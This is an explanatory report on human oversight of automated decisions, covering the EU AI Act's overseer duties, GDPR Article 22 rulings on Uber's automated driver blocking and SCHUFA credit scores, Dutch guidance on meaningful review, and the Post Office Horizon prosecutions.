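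The list does not include recognising when to escalate. An overseer with all five abilities could keep correcting the same error without reporting it. The nearest equivalent is in Article 26, which applies to the deployer. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when people use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. It must also report serious incidents immediately. A deployer can do this only if its staff pass on what they see. The EDPS notes that many organisations deploy automated systems without clear protocols for when a person should step in.

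### Two people for remote biometric identification

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that identify faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

A second checker's value depends on whether both people make the same mistakes. If each wrongly confirms one false match in ten, two independent checkers together let through one in a hundred, while a second checker who always follows the first leaves the rate at one in ten. The EDPS distinguishes sequential checks, in which a second person reviews the first decision, from parallel checks, in which neither person knows what the other decided. Parallel checks fit the word "separately" better, but Article 14 does not expressly require them.

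The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. Article 26 gives some protection in police work. Officers who search recorded material for a suspect's face may not make a decision that harms someone legally on the basis of the system's output alone.

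### Who appoints the overseer

The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers can decide how to organise their own resources to carry out the provider's oversight measures.

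Some organisations have the duties of both provider and deployer. Data Protection Report gives the example of a company that creates and uses its own AI agent to sift CVs. More often the provider and deployer are separate, and the deployer may not realise how many duties it has. A practitioner who helps companies prepare for the Act writes that many deployers read the provider's obligations and conclude that compliance is the vendor's job (*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals).

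### From an overseeable system to an able overseer

The deployer has to work with oversight measures chosen by the provider, which knows the system but may never see the office where people use it. Corrêa and colleagues argue that the Act gives the provider most of the power to decide how oversight works and treats the deployer as little more than an executor. The provider has to consider what expertise it can expect of the deployer and monitor how the system performs after the sale. The Act does not oblige the two to plan oversight together before the first use, but Corrêa and colleagues recommend that they do.

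The EDPS recounts a Polish case in which much went wrong on the deployer's side. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers had the authority to override the category, which item (d) would now require. But they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and the system presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

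Article 26 would address several of these faults. Advisers without adequate training would not meet its standard, and a manager who prohibits overrides takes away the authority that overseers must have. The workload is harder to judge because neither article mentions time. "Necessary support" could include enough time, and a regulator might reasonably find that 72 seconds per housing payment is too little. The provider could set a limit of 48 payments a day per reviewer in its instructions, which the deployer would then have to follow, but the provider has a commercial reason not to, since a low limit makes its product look slow.

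Both articles also omit the overseer's willingness to intervene. In field experiments that the EDPS describes, the Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, studied 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. It gave some of them recommendations from an AI system, using one version designed to mitigate bias and another that was not. Participants did not tend to prefer the fair recommendations, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. They had the power to disregard the system, so more training in how it worked would not necessarily have changed their decisions.

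### Complying on paper

Suppose the provider supplies the benefits office with a manual, a warning about automation bias, an explanation beside each payment, an override button and a stop button. The office keeps the logs, sends the officer on a two-day course and gives her a letter confirming that she may reject any result, but she still has to approve 400 payments a day.

The provider can reasonably claim to have complied, because its duty is to make oversight possible. Article 26 requires substantive accountability from the office in this respect, because overseers must *have* the necessary competence, and a course certificate is only evidence of that. If the officer cannot recognise a miscalculated payment, the office is in breach however complete its records are.

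An inspector may not discover that a company's overseers lack competence or authority, because the Act sets no minimum detection rate, maximum caseload or test of competence, whereas certificates and logs are easy to check. The company can therefore appear to comply until a complaint or an accident exposes the problem. A company whose overseers are able but rushed or unwilling might even comply in law, depending on how courts read "support" and "effectively". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Separate guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers are still to come.

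The Act explicitly accepts a procedural substitute from banks and other financial institutions. They fulfil the duty to monitor a high-risk system by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law. Those rules may be strict, but they were not designed to test whether a loan officer can spot an unfair credit score.

The EDPS judges oversight by its effect on decisions and contrasts meaningful involvement with a formality or symbolic gesture. Its paper offers no legal interpretation and covers automated decisions in general, including those made without AI, so it does not settle what Article 14 means by effective oversight.

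### The "liability sponge" objection

Appointing an overseer in name only can do harm. Melanie Fink, a scholar of EU law, has objected that an overseer may become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame that belongs to the people who built or bought the system. Corrêa and colleagues similarly call appointed overseers the last and weakest link in the chain. They fear that the Act places a disproportionate burden on overseers because it describes technical measures in detail but gives little guidance on how organisations should arrange oversight.

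The Act partly answers this objection. Article 26 places its duties on the deployer, so if an employer appoints an untrained officer, it is the employer that breaks the law. Corrêa and colleagues also interpret the deployer's freedom to organise oversight as including an obligation to specify the overseer's tasks and test them first. But the Act does not directly regulate who pays compensation, and it cannot stop a manager from disciplining the officer whose name is in the log. The EDPS recommends that after a failure, investigators ask why the procedures and the number of alerts left the overseer unable to act before they ask why she did not act.

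Despite these criticisms, Corrêa and colleagues defend human oversight as a crucial part of AI governance for three reasons: people can correct errors and bias, they can be held legally responsible for harm when an AI system cannot, and they can respond to circumstances the system does not take into account. For example, a teacher who talks to a failing pupil may learn that he is caring for his siblings and give him more time. The third reason is the most persuasive for Article 14, because the overseer can add information the system never had, even if she is no more accurate than the system at its own task. The "liability sponge" objection undermines the second reason, since naming a person who can be sued does not make the decisions more accurate.

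In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says who the competent overseer is or how to do the job. That is a little unfair as a criticism of Article 26, which leaves the choice to the deployer because a hospital and a bank need different people. Her complaint is fairer when applied to the lack of any method for checking that the deployer chose well.

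### Standards and what they could measure

Harmonised standards are supposed to provide some of the missing detail. These are technical specifications that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Companies do not have to use them, but once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

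The draft standard for Article 14, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), its contents were confidential, and by early 2026 it had not reached public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. The public therefore could not tell whether it would require firms to measure overseers' performance or only to document the system's features. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of 2026. Nannini and colleagues infer from the Act, not from the draft, that any standard for Article 14 will have to deal with systems that take many steps without approval.

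The draft covers Articles 12 to 14 but not Article 26. Even a strict version might therefore specify how a provider should test an override button with typical users, but leave the benefits office to decide whether its own officer is competent.

The EDPS's recommendations suggest things firms could measure, such as how often overseers agree with the system. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. That figure is a reason to investigate, but it proves little by itself. The officers' oversight was perfect if the system was right 95 per cent of the time and they rejected only its errors, but almost useless if they rejected recommendations at random. Auditors can't tell which happened without knowing which recommendations were wrong.

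Planted errors avoid this problem, and airport security already uses them. Threat Image Projection inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and then shows the screener whether she caught them, so the employer can calculate a detection rate during ordinary work. A benefits office that planted fictional claimants would have to remove them before making payments. Firms could also publish such results, as one set of principles that the EDPS discusses would require.

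### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. They did not, because the EU amended the Act a few days earlier through the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which gives late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons for postponement. As Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports, the amending law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and took effect three days later. The dates are now as follows:

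| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26 start to apply to high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | They start to apply to high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older systems intended for public authorities must comply |

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14 or Article 26. Its amendments skip from Article 11 to Article 17 and from Article 25 to Article 27, and the Commission's consolidated text of Article 14 marks no passage as new or amended. Several of its changes elsewhere in the Act still affect oversight.

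The Act originally obliged providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They now need only take measures to support its development, and do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary competence, but the general literacy rule now gives that requirement less support.

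For AI in regulated products, the Commission may also limit the application of Article 14 where product law already gives equivalent or higher protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. Machinery is no longer under the Act's main regime. The Commission must add requirements that reflect Article 14 to the separate law on machinery, so people will have to be able to oversee a factory robot. The Commission does not have to carry over Article 26, so the duty to assign a competent person to oversee the robot will have to come from another law.

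The rules for older systems may matter most in practice. If a hiring tool is first marketed in November 2027, the provider and the employers who use it will not have to meet the high-risk duties until someone significantly changes the tool's design. The provider can also keep selling new copies of the same model. Public authorities have no open-ended exemption, but a benefits office that installs its system before December 2027 and leaves the design unchanged has until August 2030 to comply.

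## Uber's automatic blocking of drivers: when human review counts in law

The AI Act's duties for overseers do not yet apply, but human review has had legal consequences under another EU law since May 2018. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the decisions that an organisation may leave to a machine alone, so organisations that want to avoid the restriction have a reason to show that a person took part. When drivers challenged the loss of their accounts in the Dutch courts, Uber argued that its staff had taken part, and the judges eventually had to decide how much a person must do for a decision to fall outside Article 22.

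### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) breaks the rule into four conditions: there must be a decision, it must have a sole basis, that basis must be automated data processing, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Although Article 22 is worded as a right, European regulators treat it as a general ban, as the lawyer van Helden (2021) explains in *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*.

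Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists three exceptions to the ban: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

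Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Read literally, that excludes any decision an employee approves with one click, including those of the benefits officer who approves 400 payments a day without seeing anyone's wages. A family she underpays would then lose both the protection of the ban and the right to have a human reconsider the payment. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) observes that much automated decision-making supplements human judgement and therefore appears to escape the ban. An earlier version of the rule, in a 1995 directive, had gone unused in practice.

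European data protection regulators tried to close this gap with guidelines, under which an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. But the record looks much the same whether the reviewer thought about the decision or only clicked a button. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) calls it almost impossible to prove from outside that a human actually made a decision.

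### Two judgments in 2021 on untested evidence

Uber's software flagged suspected fraud and low customer ratings. The drivers who went to court had lost their accounts over suspected fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, the software applied dozens of rules to detect fraud. Van Helden reports that Uber accused the drivers of posing as both passenger and driver to collect cancellation fees, or of manipulating the app to pick out expensive rides before accepting them. Uber said that a specialised risk team then investigated each signal, and that two of its members had to agree before Uber deactivated an account.

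The Amsterdam District Court reached opposite conclusions within weeks. It declared on 24 February 2021, in a judgment quoted by Zwenneblog (2022), that Uber had made its decisions about one group of drivers solely by automated means. Butler (2021), in *Court tells Uber to reinstate five UK drivers sacked by automated process*, reported that Uber had not taken part in the case. The court therefore ruled by default, and Uber asked it to set the judgment aside.

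In March, the same court rejected a separate claim by four drivers, three from Britain and one from Portugal, because it accepted that people had made the decisions. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *The Ola & Uber judgments*, explain that in Dutch civil procedure, a statement counts as proven if the other side does not contest it. The drivers had not contested Uber's description of its risk team. In the February case, nobody had presented Uber's side, so neither judgment tested what the reviewers did.

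On paper, Uber's named team and two-person rule look like convincing evidence of human review. Gellert and colleagues called the March case clear-cut because a whole team had taken the decisions. They were more impressed by a ruling against Ola, another ride-hailing company, whose software fined drivers for rides it classed as invalid. The court found that these fines affected drivers significantly and ordered Ola to explain the main criteria behind them. Gellert and colleagues knew of no earlier European court ruling that recognised such a right to an explanation.

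### Why the Court of Appeal called the reviews symbolic

The four drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for three of them. It readily found that deactivation affected them significantly, because they could no longer earn money through the app or recover what they had invested in the work, and an accusation of fraud might endanger their taxi licences. Uber had also told drivers that it might notify the police in some circumstances.

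On the word "solely", Uber again described its two reviewers. It added that internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's signal. The court replied that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation given by Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), a statement by the campaign group that supported the drivers. The court relied on several facts:

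- The reviewers worked in Krakow, and the court saw no evidence that they had contacted the three drivers or given them a chance to respond.
- Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had.
- Uber had not explained how the reviewers influenced the decisions.
- The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a temporarily blocked driver and then decided on the basis of that conversation. This detail comes from WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary.

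The court found that Uber had produced too little evidence that its reviewers were competent and did not simply approve everything. It did not find that they had actually failed in either respect. A company that relies on human review now has to show what the reviewers contributed. This largely solves the problem of proof, because Uber employs the reviewers and keeps the files, while drivers cannot find out what happened in Krakow.

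The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, nobody disputed this, and the court considered it enough to make real human intervention plausible. That inference is generous, because an interview lets the driver point out a mistake but does not show that the interviewer understood the software's signal or could reject it. A company could satisfy a court that reasons this way by adding a five-minute call to every file, but the call would be only a procedural step unless it could change the result.

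The ruling also required Uber to tell the three drivers which factors had counted in the decisions and roughly how much each weighed. Uber argued that this would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters, but the court held that these concerns did not justify withholding everything. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU, Uber responded with more information about the human review, which the court had already dismissed as symbolic. In October 2023, the District Court found that Uber owed two of the drivers €584,000 in penalties, with another €4,000 accruing each day until it complied.

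Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the appeal rulings, criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Under that limit, if a competent reviewer had studied the evidence and then followed the software, the drivers would have had no right under Article 15 to learn how the software had reached its result, even if the software had played a crucial part in the decision. Metikoš prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for an explanation although the decision was not fully automated. His objection is strong, because a person who wants to challenge a human decision needs to know what the human relied on.

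### The fine of 2026

While the drivers were in court, regulators were investigating a wider complaint. The human rights association Ligue des droits de l'Homme had filed it in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French data protection authority. The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, led the investigation because Uber has its main European establishment in Amsterdam. On 21 August 2026, the Dutch authority announced a fine of €824,990,000. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* dates the conduct to between 2018 and 2022.

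The regulator found that Uber's systems had blocked drivers temporarily when they flagged possible fraud or when customer ratings were too low, and permanently when low ratings persisted. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions. The regulator found no human intervention at all, so it did not have to decide whether a review was meaningful or symbolic. This makes the basis for the fine simpler than that of the 2023 ruling.

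The fine also shows that even a temporary block can be a decision in its own right. In fraud cases, Uber's risk team could investigate after the block, but by then the driver's income had stopped. "From one moment to the next they no longer had any income," said Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, as quoted by Reuters in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Even if a careful investigator restored the account a week later and Uber repaid the lost earnings, the driver might already have missed a car loan payment.

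One argument for blocking accounts quickly is that a fraudster can keep collecting money while a reviewer reads the file. That argument is weaker when the company can limit the loss another way. Uber could, for example, withhold a suspicious cancellation fee and let the driver keep working until someone has looked at the evidence. Low ratings give even less reason to hurry, because they accumulate over many rides.

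The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that the regulator considered the matter serious enough for a fine of this size. Uber called the fine disproportionate and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and opportunities for drivers to dispute suspensions. That reply alone does not answer the regulator's finding, because a policy can include reviews that happen only after the software has blocked a driver. Uber announced in August that it would appeal, so the courts may still reduce or annul the fine.

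In *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a collective claim published by Rechtspraak, a foundation argues that Uber's use of software to set drivers' pay and assign rides also breaches Article 22. Human review of each decision would hardly be practical, so the outcome may depend more on the exceptions to Article 22's ban than on the quality of any reviewer.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

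Uber ran the software and employed the reviewers. But in lending, one organisation often calculates a score and another acts on it, so each can say the other is responsible. The EU Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, which concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked the agency how it had reached the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

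The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The referring German court had found that lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges were also concerned that, if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

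A score can therefore fall under Article 22 even if a loan officer signs the refusal. This depends on how much the score influences the result, though the Court set no percentage. Suppose two banks each refuse 97 of every 100 applicants with poor scores. At the first, staff hardly look at the files, and three applicants get through by chance. At the second, staff examine every file and find good reason to make three exceptions. Both banks follow the score equally often, and the judgment does not settle whether both draw strongly on it. The same difficulty arises with the Spanish police officers who followed a risk score in 95 per cent of cases.

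*Automation Bias in the AI Act* also concludes from SCHUFA that a particular decision may still be automated under Article 22 even if the provider and deployer have fulfilled the AI Act's duties on automation bias and competent overseers. Those duties concern how organisations design a system and prepare its overseers, whereas Article 22 concerns what happened in the individual case. The benefits office could train its officer well and still break the law if she only passes on the program's results.

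### The Dutch regulator's test for meaningful review

The regulator that fined Uber has also described what a proper review would look like. It put a draft of Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) out for consultation in March 2025 and published the final guidance in July. The draft draws on the European guidelines, research, court decisions and the experience of the regulator's own staff. It is not a checklist, and some of those who responded wanted its legal status clarified, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*. Still, four conditions emerge from it, and they fit the Uber appeal well:

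| Condition | What the regulator looks for | What Uber showed about its reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the outcome | Reviewers may overrule the algorithm and do so when necessary | Two had to agree, so on paper either could prevent a deactivation |
| Competence | They could make the decision themselves and broadly understand the algorithm | Their qualifications and knowledge remained unclear |
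| Access to the data | They can consider all relevant facts, including some that the algorithm lacks | Protocols called for other facts, but three drivers had no chance to supply any |
| Actual consideration | They assess the individual case and have time to do so | Uber did not explain how they influenced the result |

Formal authority was thus the smallest of Uber's problems. Elsewhere, people may have that authority but be unable to use it. The regulator gives the example of a manager who receives an automatic email about an underperforming employee and sees at once that the system has confused two people, but has never been told how to correct it. Fear can also keep people from using their authority. The Polish employment advisers discussed earlier, who were reluctant to override an algorithm, had a handbook warning that the system recorded every change, and one adviser recalled a trainer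 saying that the ministry would check corrections. The regulator wants employers to assess the quality of reviews without punishing reviewers for honest mistakes.

Access to data matters because a human reviewer may find relevant facts that the software lacked. In another of the regulator's examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and the reviewer notices that he had a dentist's appointment. A reviewer limited to the algorithm's data could only repeat its assessment. But too much information can overwhelm the reviewer, and a label such as "potential fraudster" can influence her before she has read anything else.

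On competence, the regulator accepts that one person may not understand both the algorithm and the subject of the decision, especially in a field such as medicine, so a team can share the work. The regulator sets no minimum time for actual consideration because the right amount depends on the decision, but it warns against daily quotas. It also suggests that employers track how often reviewers reject results and plant occasional errors. Uber could have shown the Court of Appeal such records if it had kept them.

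Of the four abilities, the test largely covers detecting anomalies and challenging outputs, but it leaves out recognising when to escalate. The regulator says that reviewers should know where to go with concerns, and that a reviewer who notices the algorithm disproportionately flagging people with a certain level of education may have found a bias. But it does not say what should prompt a report, or when somebody should stop the system while others investigate.

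The omission follows from Article 22, which protects one person against one decision. Suppose a faulty fraud rule flags eleven honest drivers and a competent reviewer clears each of them. All eleven have had a meaningful review, even if the reviewer never reports the rule and it flags a twelfth driver the next day.

The regulator's guidance only partly covers intervention before irreversible harm. The regulator expects a person to influence the outcome before the decision becomes final, but an earlier step can cause that harm first. Its action against Uber's temporary blocks addresses this danger more directly.

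### The UK's opposite default

Britain inherited Article 22's general restriction on solely automated decisions when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now permits such decisions by default, as *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains. The restriction survives only for decisions based wholly or partly on special categories of personal data, such as health or ethnic origin. For other significant decisions, including most credit assessments, the organisation must inform people about the decision, let them make representations, enable them to obtain human intervention and let them contest the result.

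The British Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so a token click should not count. This is clearer than the EU text, which supports a similar position only through guidelines and court rulings. But the British Act lets a government minister define which circumstances amount to meaningful involvement. Depending on what the minister decides, companies may face a demanding standard or one they can meet with paperwork.

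The permissive British approach has some merit. Under the EU rule, a company that wants to automate has an incentive to add a nominal reviewer and call the decision human. A British company has less reason to do this, and it can assign its competent reviewers to the people who object instead of spreading them thinly over every case.

A human usually reviews the decision only after it has been made, and only if somebody asks. Suppose that software wrongly blocks 1,000 drivers and one in five contests the block. Even if reviewers correct every mistake they see, 800 drivers remain blocked, and the other 200 have lost income while they waited. A company could reduce both harms by telling drivers exactly what it suspects and answering objections within hours. Without such quick answers, the British safeguards let a driver challenge the decision but do little to prevent the harm.

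## The Post Office Horizon scandal: people who saw the errors but could not challenge them

The Amsterdam appeal judges expected Uber to show what its reviewers had done. When the Post Office prosecuted the people who ran its branches, English criminal courts put the burden on the defendants instead. From 1999, these managers had to keep their accounts on Horizon, conventional accounting software supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. It recorded each sale and cash delivery and calculated how much money a branch should hold. When that figure was too high, money seemed to be missing, and the Post Office demanded the difference from the manager.

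### How a wrong figure became a debt

Most of the managers, known as subpostmasters, ran a post office counter in their own shop under a contract with the Post Office. At the end of each accounting period, the manager counted the cash and stock and compared the total with Horizon's. If Horizon showed £30,000 and the branch held £28,000, the shortfall was £2,000. Theft, a typing mistake, too much change given to a customer or a software fault could each produce the same shortfall.

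The standard contract made managers liable for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, and for losses caused by their assistants, but not for losses that existed only in the software. In practice, the Post Office treated a shortfall as the manager's debt unless the manager could explain it. To start a new accounting period, a manager had to accept Horizon's figure and either pay the difference at once or agree to settle it later. Managers who disagreed with the figure could not dispute it on screen and had to phone a helpline.

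Managers also had to sign off the accounts. Some who could not pay the shortfall, and could not afford to close their branches, recorded cash they did not have so that the totals would match, which is the crime of false accounting. Their signatures were supposed to show that a responsible person had checked the accounts, but prosecutors could use them as evidence against the managers.

### The Dalmellington bug

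One fault takes its name from Dalmellington, the Scottish branch where it came to light in 2015. It is among the many that Mr Justice Fraser examined in the High Court's *Alan Bates and Others v Post Office Limited* (2019), the judgment on Horizon's reliability in a claim by 555 managers. The Dalmellington manager was moving £8,000 in cash from her main branch to a smaller outreach branch:

1. She scanned the barcode on the cash pouch, and Horizon recorded the arrival of £8,000.
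2. The screen should have moved on but did not, so she pressed Enter again.
3. Each extra press recorded another delivery of £8,000. After four entries, Horizon showed that £32,000 had arrived.
4. The pouch still held £8,000, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

A manager who had received one pouch could at least point to four identical entries, but many other faults left no such trace in the reports a branch could print.

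When Fujitsu's engineers looked for similar cases, they found 112 duplicate deliveries at 88 branches since 2010. The Post Office or the branch managers had already corrected 108 of them, but it was unclear what had happened in the other four. For five years, people had corrected individual accounts while the fault remained in the software. Managers could hardly have noticed the pattern, because each saw only one branch.

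### Josephine Hamilton's case

Josephine Hamilton ran a village shop and post office in South Warnborough, Hampshire. When Horizon showed a shortfall of about £2,000, she called the helpline. She has said that she followed its instructions and the shortfall doubled. The Post Office held her liable and took the money from her pay. As more shortfalls appeared, she remortgaged her house and eventually entered false cash figures to keep the branch open. In 2006, Post Office auditors found the accounts more than £36,000 short.

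A Post Office investigator reported that he could find no evidence that a sub-postmistress had stolen money, but the Post Office still charged her with theft and false accounting. In 2007 she pleaded guilty to false accounting. In return, the Post Office did not pursue the theft charge, on condition that she repaid the money and did not blame Horizon, so she could not raise the explanation that would have cleared her.

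Hamilton had two of the four abilities. She detected the anomaly and escalated it straight away, but the helpline staff could not find the fault either. She could not challenge the figure, because she could print a list of transactions but not see the records that might have shown why the list was wrong. She also could not intervene effectively, because although closing the branch would have prevented further shortfalls, she would have lost the business and still owed the existing debt.

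### Engineers who could see the faults and alter the accounts

Fujitsu's support staff had the information that managers lacked. They kept records of individual incidents and a Known Error Log, which described faults and how to deal with them. In the Bates case, the Post Office at first resisted disclosing the log. The High Court found that Fujitsu could insert transactions into branch accounts remotely without the manager's knowledge. In the older version of Horizon, it could make them look like the manager's own. The Post Office had denied for years that such access was possible. A manager who insisted that she had never made a particular entry might have been right, but she had no way to prove it.

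In 2010, a fault in the newer version of Horizon hid discrepancies at about 60 branches. The accounts appeared to balance on the manager's screen, while the Post Office's central records showed a gain or a loss. Staff from the Post Office and Fujitsu met to discuss the fault and noted that it could affect legal cases in which managers were disputing Horizon's data. One of the three remedies they considered was for Fujitsu to write a new figure into a branch's accounts, though they recognised that this could raise questions about tampering.

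The engineers could detect faults and correct accounts, but they did not decide whom to pursue for money or prosecute. However, Fujitsu supplied witnesses for some of the trials, and these witnesses could have told the courts about the known faults.

### Investigators and lawyers who did not check

The Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself, so its investigators and lawyers had the authority to stop them. It could also ask Fujitsu for detailed transaction data. The Court of Appeal's *Josephine Hamilton & Others v Post Office Limited* (2021) sets out how often it failed to obtain or disclose necessary evidence. In Hamilton's own case, nobody had proved that any money was missing. The judges concluded that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof, by treating shortfalls reported by an unreliable system as certain losses and leaving defendants to prove otherwise.

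Complaints from branch managers did not necessarily lead to a check. Pamela Stubbs, who ran a branch in Berkshire, reported repeated shortfalls, and by her account the Post Office promised her MP a full investigation. Neither she nor the MP received a result. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Group Litigation* quotes the High Court's judgment on the managers' contracts. The judge wrote that the investigation seemed to have consisted only of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit", which he did not consider an investigation in any normal sense.

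The Post Office asked Fujitsu, which ran the system, whether the system was at fault, and relied on the answer. An extra signature from a senior lawyer would not have helped if the lawyer relied on the same answer. The process needed someone who could read Fujitsu's error records, had no stake in recovering the money, and could suspend the debt or the prosecution until the cause was clear. An outside checker is of limited use, however, if the organisation under investigation can end the work. The Post Office later hired forensic accountants from a firm called Second Sight, but in 2015 it dismissed them and ended its mediation scheme for managers, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

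Managers were already noticing the shortfalls, so better training would not have solved the problem. They did not all need to become software experts either. It might have been enough to send a manager's report to an engineer who had to look for the cause, and to send the engineer's findings to both the manager and the prosecutor. Lin and colleagues hold that accountability should match control, but the Post Office demanded the money from the people with the least control over the software.

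### The presumption that the computer was working

English law made it easier to prosecute people without checking that the computer evidence was reliable. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer-produced document to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any malfunction had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section. Since the repeal, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. If the defendant can show that the software may have malfunctioned, the party relying on it must prove that it worked.

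This gives the defendant a fair chance only in theory. A manager needed some evidence of a malfunction before the Post Office had to prove anything, and the best evidence was in Fujitsu's error log. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports that the Post Office had argued for the change in the law and began prosecuting managers on Horizon evidence in the year the change took effect.

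The same article reports that the barrister Paul Marshall attributes the Law Commission's mistake to its false assumptions that the operator can see most computer errors and that most of them come from what the operator typed. The Dalmellington bug, in which Horizon counted the same pouch four times, shows why these assumptions are tempting. The manager could see the shortfall, and her own key presses had triggered it, so a prosecutor might easily have called it her mistake.

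A system can also be highly reliable overall but a poor guide to whether someone is a thief. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts 12 times a year, and a software fault creates a false shortfall in one of every 4,000 accounts. The software gets 99.975 per cent of the accounts right, but it creates 30 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest managers cause another 30, a shortfall is as likely to come from the software as from theft. So even if Horizon had been "robust", as the Post Office claimed, that could not have settled whether a particular manager had taken money.

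The presumption that computers work correctly has a practical justification. Computer evidence appears in a large share of prosecutions, and the Ministry of Justice warns that cases could take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked. In its press release *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the ministry also attributes the wrongful convictions to deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, and argues that no rule about computers can stop someone from misleading a court.

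That argument has some force. Complying with section 69 could become a formality. In a shoplifting case in 1993, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills had been working, although she was not a computer expert. A Fujitsu employee might have given similar assurances about Horizon. But the presumption affects decisions made before any witness gives false evidence. Prosecutors have a reason to ask for the error log if they expect to have to prove that the software worked, and a defendant whose lawyer expects the court to trust the software has a reason to plead guilty. The ministry accepts that changing the rule could help defendants to question computer evidence.

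### Attempts to change the rule

Between January and April 2025, the ministry asked for views on the presumption. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the results of automated fraud detection, and to exclude text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. In September 2026, it had not yet published a summary of the responses but said it would.

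Some members of the House of Lords tried to move faster. On 10 March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have abolished the presumption (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Courts could still have admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, but otherwise they would have had to be reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This would address much of the concern about delay, because prosecutors would not have to prove that every device was reliable in every case.

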